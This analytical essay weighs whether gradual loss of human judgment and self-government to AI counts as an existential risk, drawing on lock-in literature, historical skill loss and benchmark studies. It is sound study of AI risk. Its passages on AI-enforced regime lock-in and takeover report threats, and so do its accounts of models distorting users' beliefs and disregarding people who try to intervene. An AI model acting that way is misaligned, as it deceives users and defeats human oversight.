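The Crow could no longer count coups once they lived on the reservation, but the loss did not last forever. If humanity lost the ability to govern itself for a thousand years of a million-year future and then regained it, the loss would cover 0.1% of that future. A recoverable decline, however large, is therefore a social harm rather than an existential catastrophe. Showing that AI threatens an existential catastrophe of this kind requires evidence that people are losing important abilities and a reason why they could not get them back.

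Sienicki and Sienicki consider a loss permanent once people have no realistic means of undoing it. They add that a civilisation can recover without rebuilding today's institutions. For example, a country that replaced its lost parliament with assemblies chosen by lot would be governing itself again if the assemblies could make and reverse decisions.

### Sudden collapse and quiet decline

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two routes to an existential catastrophe. On the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt event wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. In the standard example, a superintelligence is told to make paperclips and kills people because they might switch it off. On the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller harms build up and weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

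Her own example of the accumulative route is set in 2040. Fake videos have made public debate nearly impossible, governments watch everyone, and AI has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. None of this has destroyed civilisation. Then a cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments that no longer trust one another fail to cooperate and drift into war.

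Kasirzadeh takes the decisive view to be the conventional one and quotes Ord, who wrote that by a catastrophe he means "a single decisive event", not a series of events that are bad only when added together. She reads this as requiring existential catastrophes to be sudden. But Ord may only mean that there has to be a point at which humanity fails, which fits his view that a slow disaster becomes existential at its point of no return. People might pass that point without noticing. In a passage that Kulveit and colleagues quote, Bostrom said that a whimper could take a long time to unfold, but that near-term choices might settle whether it happens.

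Even on this reading, Ord's requirement is hard to apply to a gradual loss. In the coastal town whose council slowly came to depend on an AI system, no single year was decisive. If every government on Earth became dependent in the same way over a century, and nobody could ever reverse it, the result would be no better than if it had happened in a day. It seems more sensible to require that the loss be permanent than that it happen at an identifiable time.

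Kasirzadeh's accumulative route still ends with a trigger and a collapse. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that quiet disempowerment needs neither, because people could lose their influence step by step while they grew richer. This difference affects how likely people are to recover. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, and mentions how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. That explains how a collapse could spread across the world, but not why the survivors could never rebuild. A long blackout would also switch off the AI systems, so people would have to start making decisions again, however badly. In a quiet decline, the AI systems keep working and nothing forces people to relearn how to decide for themselves.

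In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) doubts that any such decline would continue uninterrupted to its end. He objects that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, describes feedback that worsens the decline but leaves out feedback that would slow it. People interpret what is happening to them, form movements and resist, so events may branch or reverse. He borrows the historian of technology Alex Roland's image of an invention opening a door that people decide whether to go through.

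The objection is a little unfair to Kasirzadeh, whose diagram allows for partial recoveries. She also expects citizens to resist surveillance, although she thinks governments will respond by watching them more closely. But Jedlička is right that resistance is normal. Anyone who predicts a permanent loss has to explain why every attempt to reverse it would fail, including attempts by people not yet born. The four main possible explanations are that nobody is left to teach the skill, that anyone who stops delegating falls behind competitors, that people no longer notice what they have lost, and that those in power use AI to prevent change.

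### When nobody is left to teach

KunYuan thinks the danger arises mainly between generations. An adult who has come to rely on AI can retrain, because she remembers working through problems herself. Her children may grow up with systems that do this for them and never learn to do it, so they could not pass the ability on. Their own children would find it even harder to see why anyone had once trained people to do this. KunYuan calls this "intergenerational capacity rupture" and distinguishes it from ordinary decline, in which people lose something they used to have.

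A simple model shows how quickly a skill could become rare. Suppose that 10,000 people have it, and that each generation passes it on to only 60% as many people as had it before. (The figures are invented.)

| Generation | People with the skill | Share of the original number |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10,000 | 100% |
| First | 6,000 | 60% |
| Second | 3,600 | 36% |
| Third | 2,160 | about 22% |
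| Fourth | 1,296 | about 13% |
| Fifth | 778 | about 8% |

After five generations, or perhaps 125 years, more than nine-tenths of the experts have gone, but the loss can still be reversed. If the 778 who remain each trained two successors, and each later generation did the same, there would be more than 12,000 experts four generations later. Even if nothing changed, it would take 19 generations for the expected number to fall below one, so people would have nearly five centuries to change their minds.

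The model also assumes that the only way to learn the skill is from someone who already has it. A more general version is

N(next) = rN + d,

where N is the number of people with the skill, r is the number of successors per expert, and d is the number of people in each generation who learn it some other way, such as from books, from foreigners or by working it out for themselves. If r stays at 0.6 but 100 people in each generation learn it independently, the number of experts never reaches zero. It settles at 100 ÷ (1 − 0.6), which is 250.

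The skill disappears for good only if r stays below 1 however hard people try to raise it, and d stays at zero. The first condition could hold if a skill needed a minimum number of practitioners. A handful of surgeons, for example, could not staff a teaching hospital. Sahoo suggests a different kind of threshold for public institutions, where human expertise has fallen so far that a rational institution will not pay to rebuild it, because the money could go to AI systems that already do the work better. The coastal town would have to train an engineer for years before she could give useful advice about the sea wall, while the AI system can produce a plan today. This incentive could delay recovery for a very long time. But the town could still decide to pay for her training, so the loss would be irreversible only if something also prevented that decision.

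### Lost skills in Greece and Tasmania

Greece once lost writing and later regained it. In the late Bronze Age, scribes in the Mycenaean palaces kept accounts in Linear B, a script with about 90 signs for syllables. The palaces fell around 1200 BC, and the script disappeared with them. It seems that few people outside the palaces had used it, so nobody had a reason to teach it once the administrators lost their jobs. Almost no trace of writing survives from mainland Greece for roughly the next four centuries. Then, probably in the eighth century BC, Greeks adapted the alphabet of the Phoenicians, a trading people from the coast of modern Lebanon.

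The Greeks regained writing by adopting a better script rather than recovering Linear B. The alphabet had about two dozen letters, and far more people could learn it. This fits Sienicki and Sienicki's point that a recovery need not restore what was there before. The recovery also depended on outsiders. The Phoenicians had kept writing throughout, and so had Greek speakers on Cyprus, who used a different script. In the model's terms, r had fallen to zero on the mainland but d had not.

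Tasmanians had no outsiders to learn from after rising seas cut the island off from the rest of Australia more than 10,000 years ago. Archaeologists have found bone tools and fish remains at older sites, but hardly any at sites from the last 3,000 years before Europeans arrived. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued in 2004 that these skills were lost because the isolated population was small. Learners usually copy an expert imperfectly and only occasionally do better, so a small population may produce too few improvements to make up for the errors.

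Other researchers dispute this. Tasmanians may have given up fishing because seals and shellfish provided more food for the same effort, and they may have stopped making bone tools because they no longer needed them. If so, they made a sensible choice and lost little. Researchers cannot tell from the remains alone whether people forgot how to fish or saw no point in it. With AI, it will be similarly hard to tell whether people who stop drafting their own arguments have lost the ability or just have better things to do.

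If AI systems took over judgment everywhere, people would have no neighbouring society to relearn it from. But they would have far better records than either society had, and perhaps machines that could teach them.

### Records and AI tutors

The fires that destroyed the Mycenaean palaces preserved some of their clay tablets by baking them. Michael Ventris deciphered the script, Linear B, in 1952, more than 3,000 years after the last scribe had died. Records can therefore make recovery possible long after every expert has gone. But the tablets mostly list things such as sheep, oil and workers. They do not record how scribes learned their trade, or what an official did when two villages claimed the same flock. An archive of court rulings has the same limitation, because reading the reasons judges gave does not replace the experience of hearing cases.

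Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that writing records too little of a person's thinking for us to know what the Bible's writers would have said about modern technology. They expect advanced AI to make it possible to store whole minds, either AI systems or digital copies of human brains, and ask them about new situations. They are interested in preserving values, but the same method could preserve expertise. For example, a future student might question a judge's stored mind about a difficult case.

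KunYuan doubts that AI could help in this way, because a tool that removes difficulty cannot restore an ability that people develop only through difficulty. This is true of a system that hands over finished answers, but some AI tutors make students work through the steps themselves. Such a tutor could give a trainee judge a messy file, refuse to tell her what the case was about, and then argue for whichever side she had neglected.

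The harder problem is that she would be learning from an AI how to spot AI's mistakes. If the tutor and the court's drafting system missed the same errors, the exercises would not reveal them. Old case files and teachers trained elsewhere would help, because their mistakes would at least be different. She would also need a reason to take the course and a court that let her use what she learned.

### Competition and forgetting

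KunYuan expects competition to remove that reason. Once schools, employers and governments all rely on AI, anyone who goes back to slower methods will be at a disadvantage. A law firm that made its juniors research cases unaided would charge more and take longer than its rivals. Eventually, even suggesting a return to slower methods might seem irrational.

Competition of this kind stops a firm from acting alone, but firms could still act together. A bar association could require every trainee to pass an examination without AI, and then no firm would lose clients by preparing its juniors for it. Programming contests already ban AI for everyone. Coordination between countries is much harder, because no authority can bind them all. Finnveden and colleagues speculate that rival governments might jointly build AI systems to enforce a compromise between them, and trust these systems more than they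 trust one another. Such systems could enforce a treaty guaranteeing that people keep making certain decisions, but they could also enforce a much worse agreement.

A society has to know that something is wrong before it will agree to such rules. People who have never framed a problem for themselves may not know, and KunYuan argues that formal safeguards such as an off switch would not help them. Somebody has to recognise that the system has made a mistake before they will use the switch. People who depend on the system for the evidence, the options and the explanations may never have grounds for suspicion.

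This is a serious obstacle, but ignorance alone seems unlikely to last for ever. People can read old novels in which juries argue all night. Some communities would probably use AI less than others, and travellers would notice the difference. The systems will sometimes fail in obvious ways. Any of these could make people curious about what their ancestors did, unless someone had an interest in keeping them from finding out.

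### When those in power prevent change

Even regimes that wanted to last for ever have ended. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that AGI could remove each of the main causes.

| What has ended or changed regimes | Historical example | Why AGI might remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years | A world government would have no foreign rivals |
| Ageing and death | Succession changed the course of communist rule in the Soviet Union and China | AI systems do not age, and medicine might stop people from ageing |
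| New technology that favours new values | The printing press helped Protestantism to spread | A regime that was already dominant could keep control of new inventions, and eventually there might be few left to make |
| Rebellion | Armies have overthrown governments or refused to defend them | Loyal AI systems could replace soldiers, police and officials |

Finnveden and colleagues then describe how such a regime could keep its purpose unchanged. It would first store a detailed version of its values, probably as an AI system, and keep many copies in different places. Errors are easy to correct if the copies fail independently. If each has a 1% chance of damage to a given piece of data, a majority of three copies will be wrong about 3 times in 10,000, and a majority of five about once in 100,000.

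A bigger difficulty is that AI systems have to keep learning, which might change their goals. The regime could regularly restore them to an earlier state, or have a fresh copy of the original judge any important decision. It could also put the same question to many copies with different experiences and take a majority vote. At the extreme, it could forbid any line of thought that made its systems doubt their principles, even if this ended philosophical inquiry.

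Finnveden and colleagues conclude that institutions of this kind could last for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions, but they don't claim that this is likely. They are most confident about storing the information and defending a regime that already dominates the world, and less confident about building AI systems that reliably share the regime's goals and keep them. If nobody learns to build such systems, they think AI systems with goals of their own may run the world instead, which would also disempower people permanently. They assume AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. Some of the historical evidence is also weaker than it looks. For example, they mention an analysis by Anders Sandberg which found that, without ageing, the average dictator would have stayed in power only four years longer.

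A stable institution could protect people's self-government by resisting every kind of change except those they chose by voting. This complicates the usual definition of lock-in as a state that has become extremely hard to change. Finnveden and colleagues prefer to say that a feature of the future is locked in once there is much less uncertainty about how it will turn out. Their definition includes both human extinction and a wise society settling on its values after long reflection. The usual definition is more useful for a capacity-based account, because it depends on whether people could still change things if they wanted to.

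The philosopher William MacAskill prefers the definition by Finnveden and colleagues. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he objects to the older wording because, in some of the cases that matter most, the people in charge could change course at any time but never will. (A capacity-based definition can still count these cases, because everyone else would be unable to change anything.) He also thinks that the citizens of a future dictatorship would probably support it, because the regime could design them to, and that it would then not need to spy on them. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), he and Fin Moorhouse describe a simpler way to keep AI officials loyal, in which a regime saves a copy of one perfectly loyal model and keeps replacing its workforce with fresh copies.

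Designed citizens would combine the problem of power with the problem of forgetting. They would be unable to miss their freedom even when they read about its history, so nobody would have to hide that history from them. However, MacAskill's prediction depends on technology that does not yet exist for human beings, and on a regime with no rivals that might expose its citizens to other ideas.

A regime would not need all of this from the start. MacAskill imagines a world government that can hold on to power for 10 years. It uses that time to secure the next 20, and those 20 to secure the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The point of no return could therefore come long before anyone had the technology to rule for ever.

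The idea also helps distinguish a very long loss from a permanent one. Suppose people have a 1% chance of regaining self-government in the first generation. If the chance stays at 1% in each later generation, they are about 99% likely to succeed within 500 generations, or about 12,500 years, which is a short time in a future of a million years. If the chance halves with every generation, they have only about a 2% chance of ever succeeding.

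Competition, forgetting and a lack of teachers could all make the chance of recovery small. They might also make it shrink for a while, as each generation knew less than its parents. But it would probably stop shrinking once the last experts had died, since people first developed law and science without teachers. A regime that wants to stay in power can keep reducing the chance by looking for each remaining way out and closing it. It makes little difference whether people or AI systems run the regime, as long as they keep trying to prevent recovery.

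If people drift into dependence on AI and nobody acts to keep them there, the dependence is therefore more likely to last a very long time than to be permanent. It could still lead to a permanent loss by making a takeover easier. A population that had stopped checking its government's decisions would find it hard to notice someone using 10 years in power to secure another 20.

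## How the claim could be measured, tested and refuted

A country at war may suspend elections, censor newspapers and leave every decision to a handful of ministers. Its citizens have little influence, but they can expect to get it back when the war ends. In another country, people vote, sue and strike freely while their government hands the army and the police to AI systems that nobody will be able to recall. They have more influence today than the citizens of the country at war, but they are less likely to have it in the future.

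In their preprint of October 2026, Sienicki and Sienicki use two quantities to keep such cases apart. H is the effective influence that people have at a given time, from 0 (none) to 1 (strong). Q is the probability that they avoid losing it permanently, given some hazardous process such as the spread of AI through government:

Q = P(no permanent loss of agency | hazardous process).

Both quantities refer to humanity as a whole, but they are easier to picture for single countries. In an invented example, the country at war might have an H of 0.2 and a Q of 0.95, and the other country an H of 0.8 and a Q of 0.3. Someone who measured only present influence would worry more about the country at war, although the other country's low Q makes it the greater concern.

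Neither a low H nor a low Q proves a permanent loss. When H is low, people may still have realistic ways to regain their influence. Q is only a forecast, and unlikely recoveries sometimes happen. Waiting cannot settle the question, because a society that has failed to recover for fifty years may still recover in the sixtieth.

Researchers have not agreed how to measure either H or Q. For H, they have not settled what a value of 0.5 would mean, which decisions should count, or whether a country where a tenth of the adults hold all the influence should score higher than one where everybody has a little. Q is a probability, so it runs from 0 to 1, but two estimates are comparable only if they assume the same process, definition of loss and period. One researcher could report 0.9 and another 0.4 without disagreeing, if one meant the next fifty years and the other the next five thousand.

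Sienicki and Sienicki suggest estimating narrower probabilities, such as how often people detect a dangerous action while they can still respond, and how often they then stop it. If an organisation detected 80% of dangerous actions in time and stopped 70% of those, it would stop 56% of all dangerous actions. That figure would be useful, but it would not show whether the other 44% did lasting damage.

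### What researchers have measured so far

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. They looked for three ways in which a conversation could disempower the user. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest:

- **Reality distortion.** The AI leads her to believe that the forest is only scrubland.
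- **Value judgment distortion.** She lets the AI decide whether jobs matter more than wildlife.
- **Action distortion.** She has the AI write her comment to the planners, and it does not express her view.

One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". It rated the potential for reality distortion as severe in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Severe ratings for the other two kinds were rarer, but each appeared in more than 1 conversation in 10,000. Conversations about personal matters carried the most risk. About 8% of those about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

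These figures describe the harm a conversation could lead to, and signs of actual harm were less common. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In 0.018%, users had acted against their own values, typically by sending a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, and expressed regret in phrases such as "It wasn't me." Sharma and colleagues regard these rates as a lower bound because they could detect only harm that showed in the same conversation.

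The ratings could also be too high. They fell within one level of a human's rating more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale, a one-level error can make a moderate case count as severe. Among users who seemed to treat Claude as an authority, the second most common group was people who had cast themselves as Claude's master.

Anthropic studied its own product and used its own models to rate the conversations. Two of the four authors worked elsewhere, and other companies could repeat the analysis with the published prompts, but outsiders cannot check the conversations. But the results are unfavorable to the company. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Such conversations also became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, although Sharma and colleagues do not know why, and the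 mix of people who leave feedback may have changed.

The study measures how users and a model behave in single conversations, and it deliberately does not measure what users can do without the model. The woman whose comment misstates her view can still write a comment herself. A man who asks Claude for a hundred romantic messages may have lost the ability to write them, or he may just be nervous, and the transcript would look much the same either way.

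*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) measured only the behaviour of models. It defines human agency as a person's capacity to shape their future deliberately through action, and tests six behaviours by which an AI assistant might support it. For each behaviour, GPT-4.1 wrote and selected 500 messages from imaginary users. Twenty-five models answered them, and another model, o3, marked the replies by deducting points from ten.

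| Behaviour | What the imaginary user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding value manipulation | Puts an unusual value, such as a love of palindromes, ahead of money | 42.1% |
| Correcting misinformation | Writes a dense paragraph with one false claim in it | 39.6% |
| Leaving important decisions to the user | Asks the model to make a major life decision and promises to act on it | 39.2% |
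| Encouraging learning | Asks for guidance on a problem without the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintaining social boundaries | Asks the model to be, say, a romantic partner or financial adviser | 33.0% |
| Asking clarifying questions | Leaves out information that the model needs | 24.2% |

In one test, a statistics student asked for help working out why a measure of fit kept falling as she added variables, but did not want a direct explanation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggested an experiment with random variables and scored 10. The older Claude 3 Haiku explained the answer and scored 0.

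Newer models did not always do better. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 93.5% for maintaining social boundaries, while the later Claude 4 Sonnet scored 12.7%. No company led on every measure. Anthropic's models were the most likely to leave important decisions to users (59.5%, against 17.8% for xAI's), but they did worst at respecting unusual values. All these models are at least a year old, so the scores are a poor guide to the models people use in late 2026.

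The benchmark also depends on a contested idea of what helps people. An experienced user, for example, may prefer a sensible guess to a clarifying question. When 468 people marked a sample of 900 replies, the agreement between one person and the average of the others was 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The agreement between the o3 model's scores and the human average was 0.58. Sturgeon and colleagues warn against treating the scores as an objective measure of agency. Each test is also a single message in English, so the results cannot show whether people who use a high-scoring model for a year end up with more control over their lives. Sturgeon and colleagues recommend randomised trials to study this.

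*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a much broader benchmark from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, sorts AI risks into 94 dimensions and tests 22 models, both normally and with five techniques for getting round their safeguards. It highlights the loss of human agency and control as one of the major risks. Most models did well on long-studied dangers such as hate speech, but worse on catastrophic and existential risks, which Tong and colleagues admit are still poorly defined. Models working on their own tended to fixate on the goal and disregard people who tried to intervene.

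A bad score on either benchmark shows a dangerous tendency in a model, which is a good reason not to put it in charge of anything important. But the score doesn't show that people have lost influence, since they can read the result and refuse to use the model. Neither the benchmarks nor the study of Claude conversations measures the condition of a society. To find out whether people still govern themselves, a researcher would have to check whether anyone in courts, ministries and schools can still overrule the AI.

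### How the thesis could turn out to be wrong

KunYuan accepts that so sweeping a diagnosis needs conditions under which it would fail, and proposes three:

- **Recovery.** AI weakens people's judgment and responsibility in schools, courts and science, but reform and retraining restore them.
- **Clear distinctions.** Institutions that rely heavily on AI can still tell its help from human judgment, and ideas such as evidence and responsibility keep their meaning.
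- **The next generation.** People who grow up with AI can still define problems, check evidence and take responsibility, perhaps better than their parents could, and they pass these abilities on.

KunYuan also lists facts that would not count against the thesis: the economy is growing, courts are deciding cases, a human being signs every document, AI recommendations are usually correct, and people can switch the systems off. KunYuan calls objections based on these facts "pseudo-falsification", because all of them could be true of a society whose members no longer exercised judgment. The essay compares such objections to ruling out a disease that destroys the sense of pain because the patient reports no pain.

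The comparison is fair, but healthy people feel no pain either, so a patient's report of no pain should hardly change the doctor's mind. Suppose someone thinks a country's institutions are equally likely to be hollow or sound, and expects hollow institutions to get through an ordinary year smoothly 90% of the time and sound ones 95% of the time. After a smooth year, they should lower the probability that the institutions are hollow from 50% to just under 49%. KunYuan is therefore right that smooth running is weak evidence against the thesis, but it is not evidence for it. Treating every efficient office as a symptom of hollowness makes the thesis impossible to refute.

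A crisis tests the claim far better than routine operation does. KunYuan expects the danger to show in unfamiliar situations that the AI systems' data and models do not cover, when people suddenly need judgment they have stopped using or never acquired. If hollow institutions would cope with such a crisis 20% of the time and sound ones 80% of the time, then seeing institutions cope should lower the probability that they are hollow from 50% to 20%. Coping can therefore count heavily against the thesis if the crisis was new and people, not AI systems, worked out what to do. For the same reason, an official noticing a subtle fault and switching the system off in time is strong evidence against the thesis, while the mere existence of an off switch is weak evidence.

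A less obvious obstacle to refuting the thesis is that none of its three conditions includes a number or a date. KunYuan does not say how soon retraining would have to work. The essay requires people to pass on their abilities beyond "a small group of highly trained people", but does not specify how widely. If retraining succeeded with today's adults, a defender could reply that the real damage would appear in their children, and nobody could check that before the 2040s.

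A single recovery would show that a particular loss of human judgment, knowledge or self-government was not permanent, but no number of failed attempts at recovery could prove that it was. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) separates observable risks, such as lost jobs and concentrated power, from speculative ones, such as misaligned superintelligence, and urges governments to deal with the observable risks. Its case against the speculative ones relies on what AI had not done by November 2025, and evidence of that kind dates quickly. The permanent loss of human capacities belongs partly in each category, because researchers can observe that judges no longer look for missing precedents but not whether any future judge will do so again.

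### Four tests

The following tests are this report's own suggestions. They apply to institutions or professions, and each could produce a result that its designers did not expect.

| Test | Result that would support the thesis | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the AI and measure how well people work | Performance drops below the level before AI and stays there despite retraining | Performance drops at first but recovers within months |
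| Plant errors in the AI's work | People catch fewer each year, even with enough time and a reason to look | People keep catching about as many, including errors in how the AI framed the problem |
| Try to reverse a decision that AI supported | People with the authority to reverse it repeatedly fail to do so | The reversal takes effect and lasts, even against powerful interests |
| Have experts teach novices, who later teach others | Each new group does worse without AI, and extra teaching does not close the gap | New groups match or outperform people who trained before AI |

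For the withdrawal test, a court service could switch off the AI drafting system in twenty randomly chosen courts for six months. Work would slow down at once, as it does whenever a familiar tool breaks, so the first few weeks would prove little. Experienced lawyers could then compare the rulings with those from before the system arrived, without knowing which were which. If the judges recovered by the end of the trial, they had only been out of practice. If they were still doing badly after a year of further training, the loss would be much more serious.

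Airports use something like the error test: software adds images of fake weapons to X-ray scans to see whether staff notice. A court could run the test on old, closed cases, so that no real tenant would lose her home because of a planted error. The errors should include a wrong date, a missing precedent and a case filed under the wrong heading, because someone who still spots wrong dates may no longer ask what the case is about. Earlier experiments with wrong AI answers mostly used puzzles, where the researchers had already defined the problem.

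A test of judgment also has to count false alarms. Suppose 10 of 100 files contain a planted error. One judge flags 9 of them but also 60 of the 90 sound files, while another flags 7 and only 5 sound ones. The second shows better judgment despite catching fewer errors, because the first flags sound files almost as readily as flawed ones.

Trying to reverse a decision tests people's power more than their skill. If the council in the coastal town voted to put money back into the sea wall against the AI system's advice, researchers could check whether the money arrived and whether the next budget took it away again. They would need to compare this with reversals of decisions made without AI, because governments have always found it hard to reverse decisions. If nobody tried to reverse one, residents might be satisfied with the system or might not have noticed its mistakes. To look for missed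 mistakes, the council could choose a few decisions at random each year and work them out again from the beginning.

The test with novices would take longest. A group of hospitals could randomly assign trainee doctors to start using AI either on their first day or after two years, with close supervision to protect patients. Both groups would later examine patients without AI and without being told what might be wrong. Some of them would then teach the next intake. A gap between the groups that closed with practice would be an ordinary training problem, but a gap that grew from one intake to the next would be the best available evidence that people were failing to pass the skill on.

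Supporters and sceptics should agree on what would refute the thesis before anyone sees the results. For example, they might agree that it has failed for a profession if its members catch at least nine-tenths as many planted errors in 2036 as in 2027. Someone would have to measure the 2027 figure while plenty of people still remember how to do the job without AI.

Bad results on all four tests in many countries would show that H was low, but they would be a reason to lower Q only if serious attempts at repair had also failed. Good results would be easier to interpret, because people who can work without AI, catch its mistakes, overrule it and train successors still have their judgment and self-government, though they might lose them later. None of the tests covers the making of meaning.

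### How well founded the wider literature is

Academic writing on existential risk from AI contains little evidence of this kind. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) surveyed peer-reviewed papers on AI that escapes human control. They searched two large academic databases in September 2024 and found 233 records. Removing duplicates and papers that did not focus on the subject left 81, and at least two of the three reviewers read each one.

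Bareis and colleagues found bold claims with weak support. Many papers define dangerous AI by comparing it with human beings or by assuming that it will become conscious, often without explaining how. Estimates of probabilities and dates are common and vary enormously. Dung, for example, argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, while Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini speculate that a type of AI based on language models could reduce the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI to about 0.05%. Bareis and colleagues think that such figures make speculation look precise. Neither Dung's conclusion nor the survey behind the 5% figure for "p(doom)" separates extinction from outcomes that people survive.

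Almost none of the 81 papers discuss the social, economic and material conditions in which AI develops, which is the most serious gap for a capacity-based account. A gradual loss of judgment or self-government would happen through courts, schools and markets, whereas the danger from a machine that escaped from a laboratory might depend little on such institutions. The work on gradual disempowerment and policy myopia does describe institutions, but it relies mainly on historical parallels and on models whose key quantities nobody has measured.

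The review by Bareis and colleagues has limits. They are openly critical of the field, and they excluded the preprints, books and blogs where much of its debate takes place. Their search ended before *Gradual Disempowerment* appeared in 2025. They hold that nobody can prove or disprove these futures, only judge how plausible they are. That is true of a permanent outcome, but researchers can test many of the steps that would lead to it.

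A few of the 81 papers take the more practical approach of focusing on what AI might damage, such as safety, human rights or autonomy, rather than on what AI is. Bajgar and Horenovsky, for instance, concentrate on rights such as life, property and freedom from torture, which both a simple recommendation system and an advanced AI might threaten. A capacity-based definition is practical in the same way, because a hospital can test whether its doctors still notice a planted error without first deciding what counts as superintelligence.

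## How much weight the broader risk deserves beside extinction

A government needs to estimate how likely a loss of human capacities is, how bad it would be, how likely it is to last, and how much difference spending would make. It needs these estimates to decide how much to spend on the problem and how much on keeping engineered viruses out of the wrong hands. A hospital that finds its doctors missing planted errors knows it has a problem, but neither that finding nor the label "existential" provides the estimates.

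### A comparison with invented numbers

Suppose extinction has a 2% chance of happening this century and would destroy all the value of the future, while a worldwide loss of human judgment and self-government has a 10% chance and would destroy 30% of that value. The expected loss from each is its probability, times the share of value lost, times the chance that the loss is permanent.

| Invented figures | Probability | Share of value lost | Chance that it is permanent | Expected loss |
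|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 2% | 100% | 100% | 2% |
| Capacity loss that nobody can undo | 10% | 30% | 100% | 3% |
| Capacity loss with an even chance of being undone | 10% | 30% | 50% | 1.5% |

Capacity loss comes out as bad as extinction if it has a two-thirds chance of being permanent, and worse if the chance is higher. The chance may well be below two-thirds if people drift into dependence, but it could be above that under a regime that works to prevent recovery.

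The calculation leaves out any loss that people later reverse. This is a fair approximation if they recover within a few centuries and the future lasts for millions of years, though people living in those centuries would still suffer the loss. It also leaves out the risk that people who cannot correct their mistakes will eventually go extinct because of one. If capacity loss brought a 10% chance of later extinction, it would destroy another 7% of the original value on average, raising its expected loss from 3% to 3.7%.

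The best use of money depends on how much it can reduce each risk, as well as on each risk's expected loss. If $1 billion could cut the chance of extinction by a tenth but the chance of capacity loss by only a twentieth, it would save an expected 0.2% of the future's value if spent on extinction and 0.15% if spent on capacity loss. The government should then start with extinction, even though capacity loss has the larger expected loss.

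A loss of 30% is too small to be an existential catastrophe by Ord's or Greaves's standards, but it would count as one under a capacity-based definition. The expected loss is 3% whichever definition is used, so the choice should not affect how much a government spends.

### Why no agreed estimates exist

The 2023 survey of AI researchers behind the 5% figure for "p(doom)" combined extinction and disempowerment in a single question, which asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). Between 41% and 51% of respondents, depending on which of three versions of the question they saw, put the chance above 10%.

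Others still ask about extinction and disempowerment in a single question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of an event at Harvard University using a version of this question. The median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among the researchers. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, cites a survey from December 2024 in which a quarter of researchers put the chance of "extinction or extreme disempowerment" at 1% or less and another quarter put it at 25% or more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that people use "doom" to mean extinction, existential catastrophe or permanent disempowerment. But it gives 14.4% as researchers' average estimate of "extinction risk" within 100 years, although the 2023 survey's question about that period also included disempowerment.

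A few surveys separate extinction from the broader risk, but none gives the figures needed to compare them. In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults, 53% thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, and 63% thought it somewhat or very likely to advance beyond human control, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). These are shares of people, not probabilities, and the question about control did not cover whether people could ever regain it.

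The 272 experts consulted for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* rated the loss of human agency as one of 24 separate risks. On average, they gave each risk more than a 5% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030, even if governments and companies took practical precautions. But "catastrophic" could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or damage to something intangible such as democratic norms, all of which fall far short of extinction. The researchers acknowledge in a footnote that these harms may not be equivalent, and that authoritarian lock-in might be comparable to 100 million deaths rather than one million. If so, two experts could give the same rating to harms of very different sizes.

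The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* also reports experts' answers to separate questions asked in the spring of 2026. If AI advances rapidly, the median expert sees a 10% chance that by 2100 it will cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The same experts see roughly a 25% chance that at least two of the eight democracies among the ten largest economies will have become authoritarian by 2040. But humanity could survive the catastrophe, and the two countries could become democracies again.

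In The Indian Express' *The AI race has a bigger risk than extinction*, the corporate adviser Sridharan objects that nobody has an empirical method for calculating the chance of extinction from an intelligence that does not yet exist. The objection applies at least as strongly to capacity loss, because forecasters who disagree about extinction still agree on what it would look like, while nobody has settled how much influence people would have to lose, or for how long, to count as capacity loss.

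### How the ranking depends on moral theory

Two people who agreed on every probability could still rank the risks differently. Greaves explains that the view that extinction is enormously bad follows most naturally from totalism, which adds together the welfare of everyone who ever lives. Extinction prevents a vast number of future lives. Capacity loss matters to a totalist only if it makes those lives worse or fewer, so the table's figure of 30% of the future's value lost could be much too high. If AI systems looked after people so well that only 5% was lost, the expected loss would fall to 0.5%, a quarter of the figure for extinction.

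Other theories give weight only to people who will exist anyway. In practice this mostly means people alive today, because an event as large as an AI takeover would change who meets whom and therefore who is born. Greaves considers it less clear what these theories imply about extinction. Under them, the lives extinction would prevent don't count, but it can still be bad because it would kill everyone alive.

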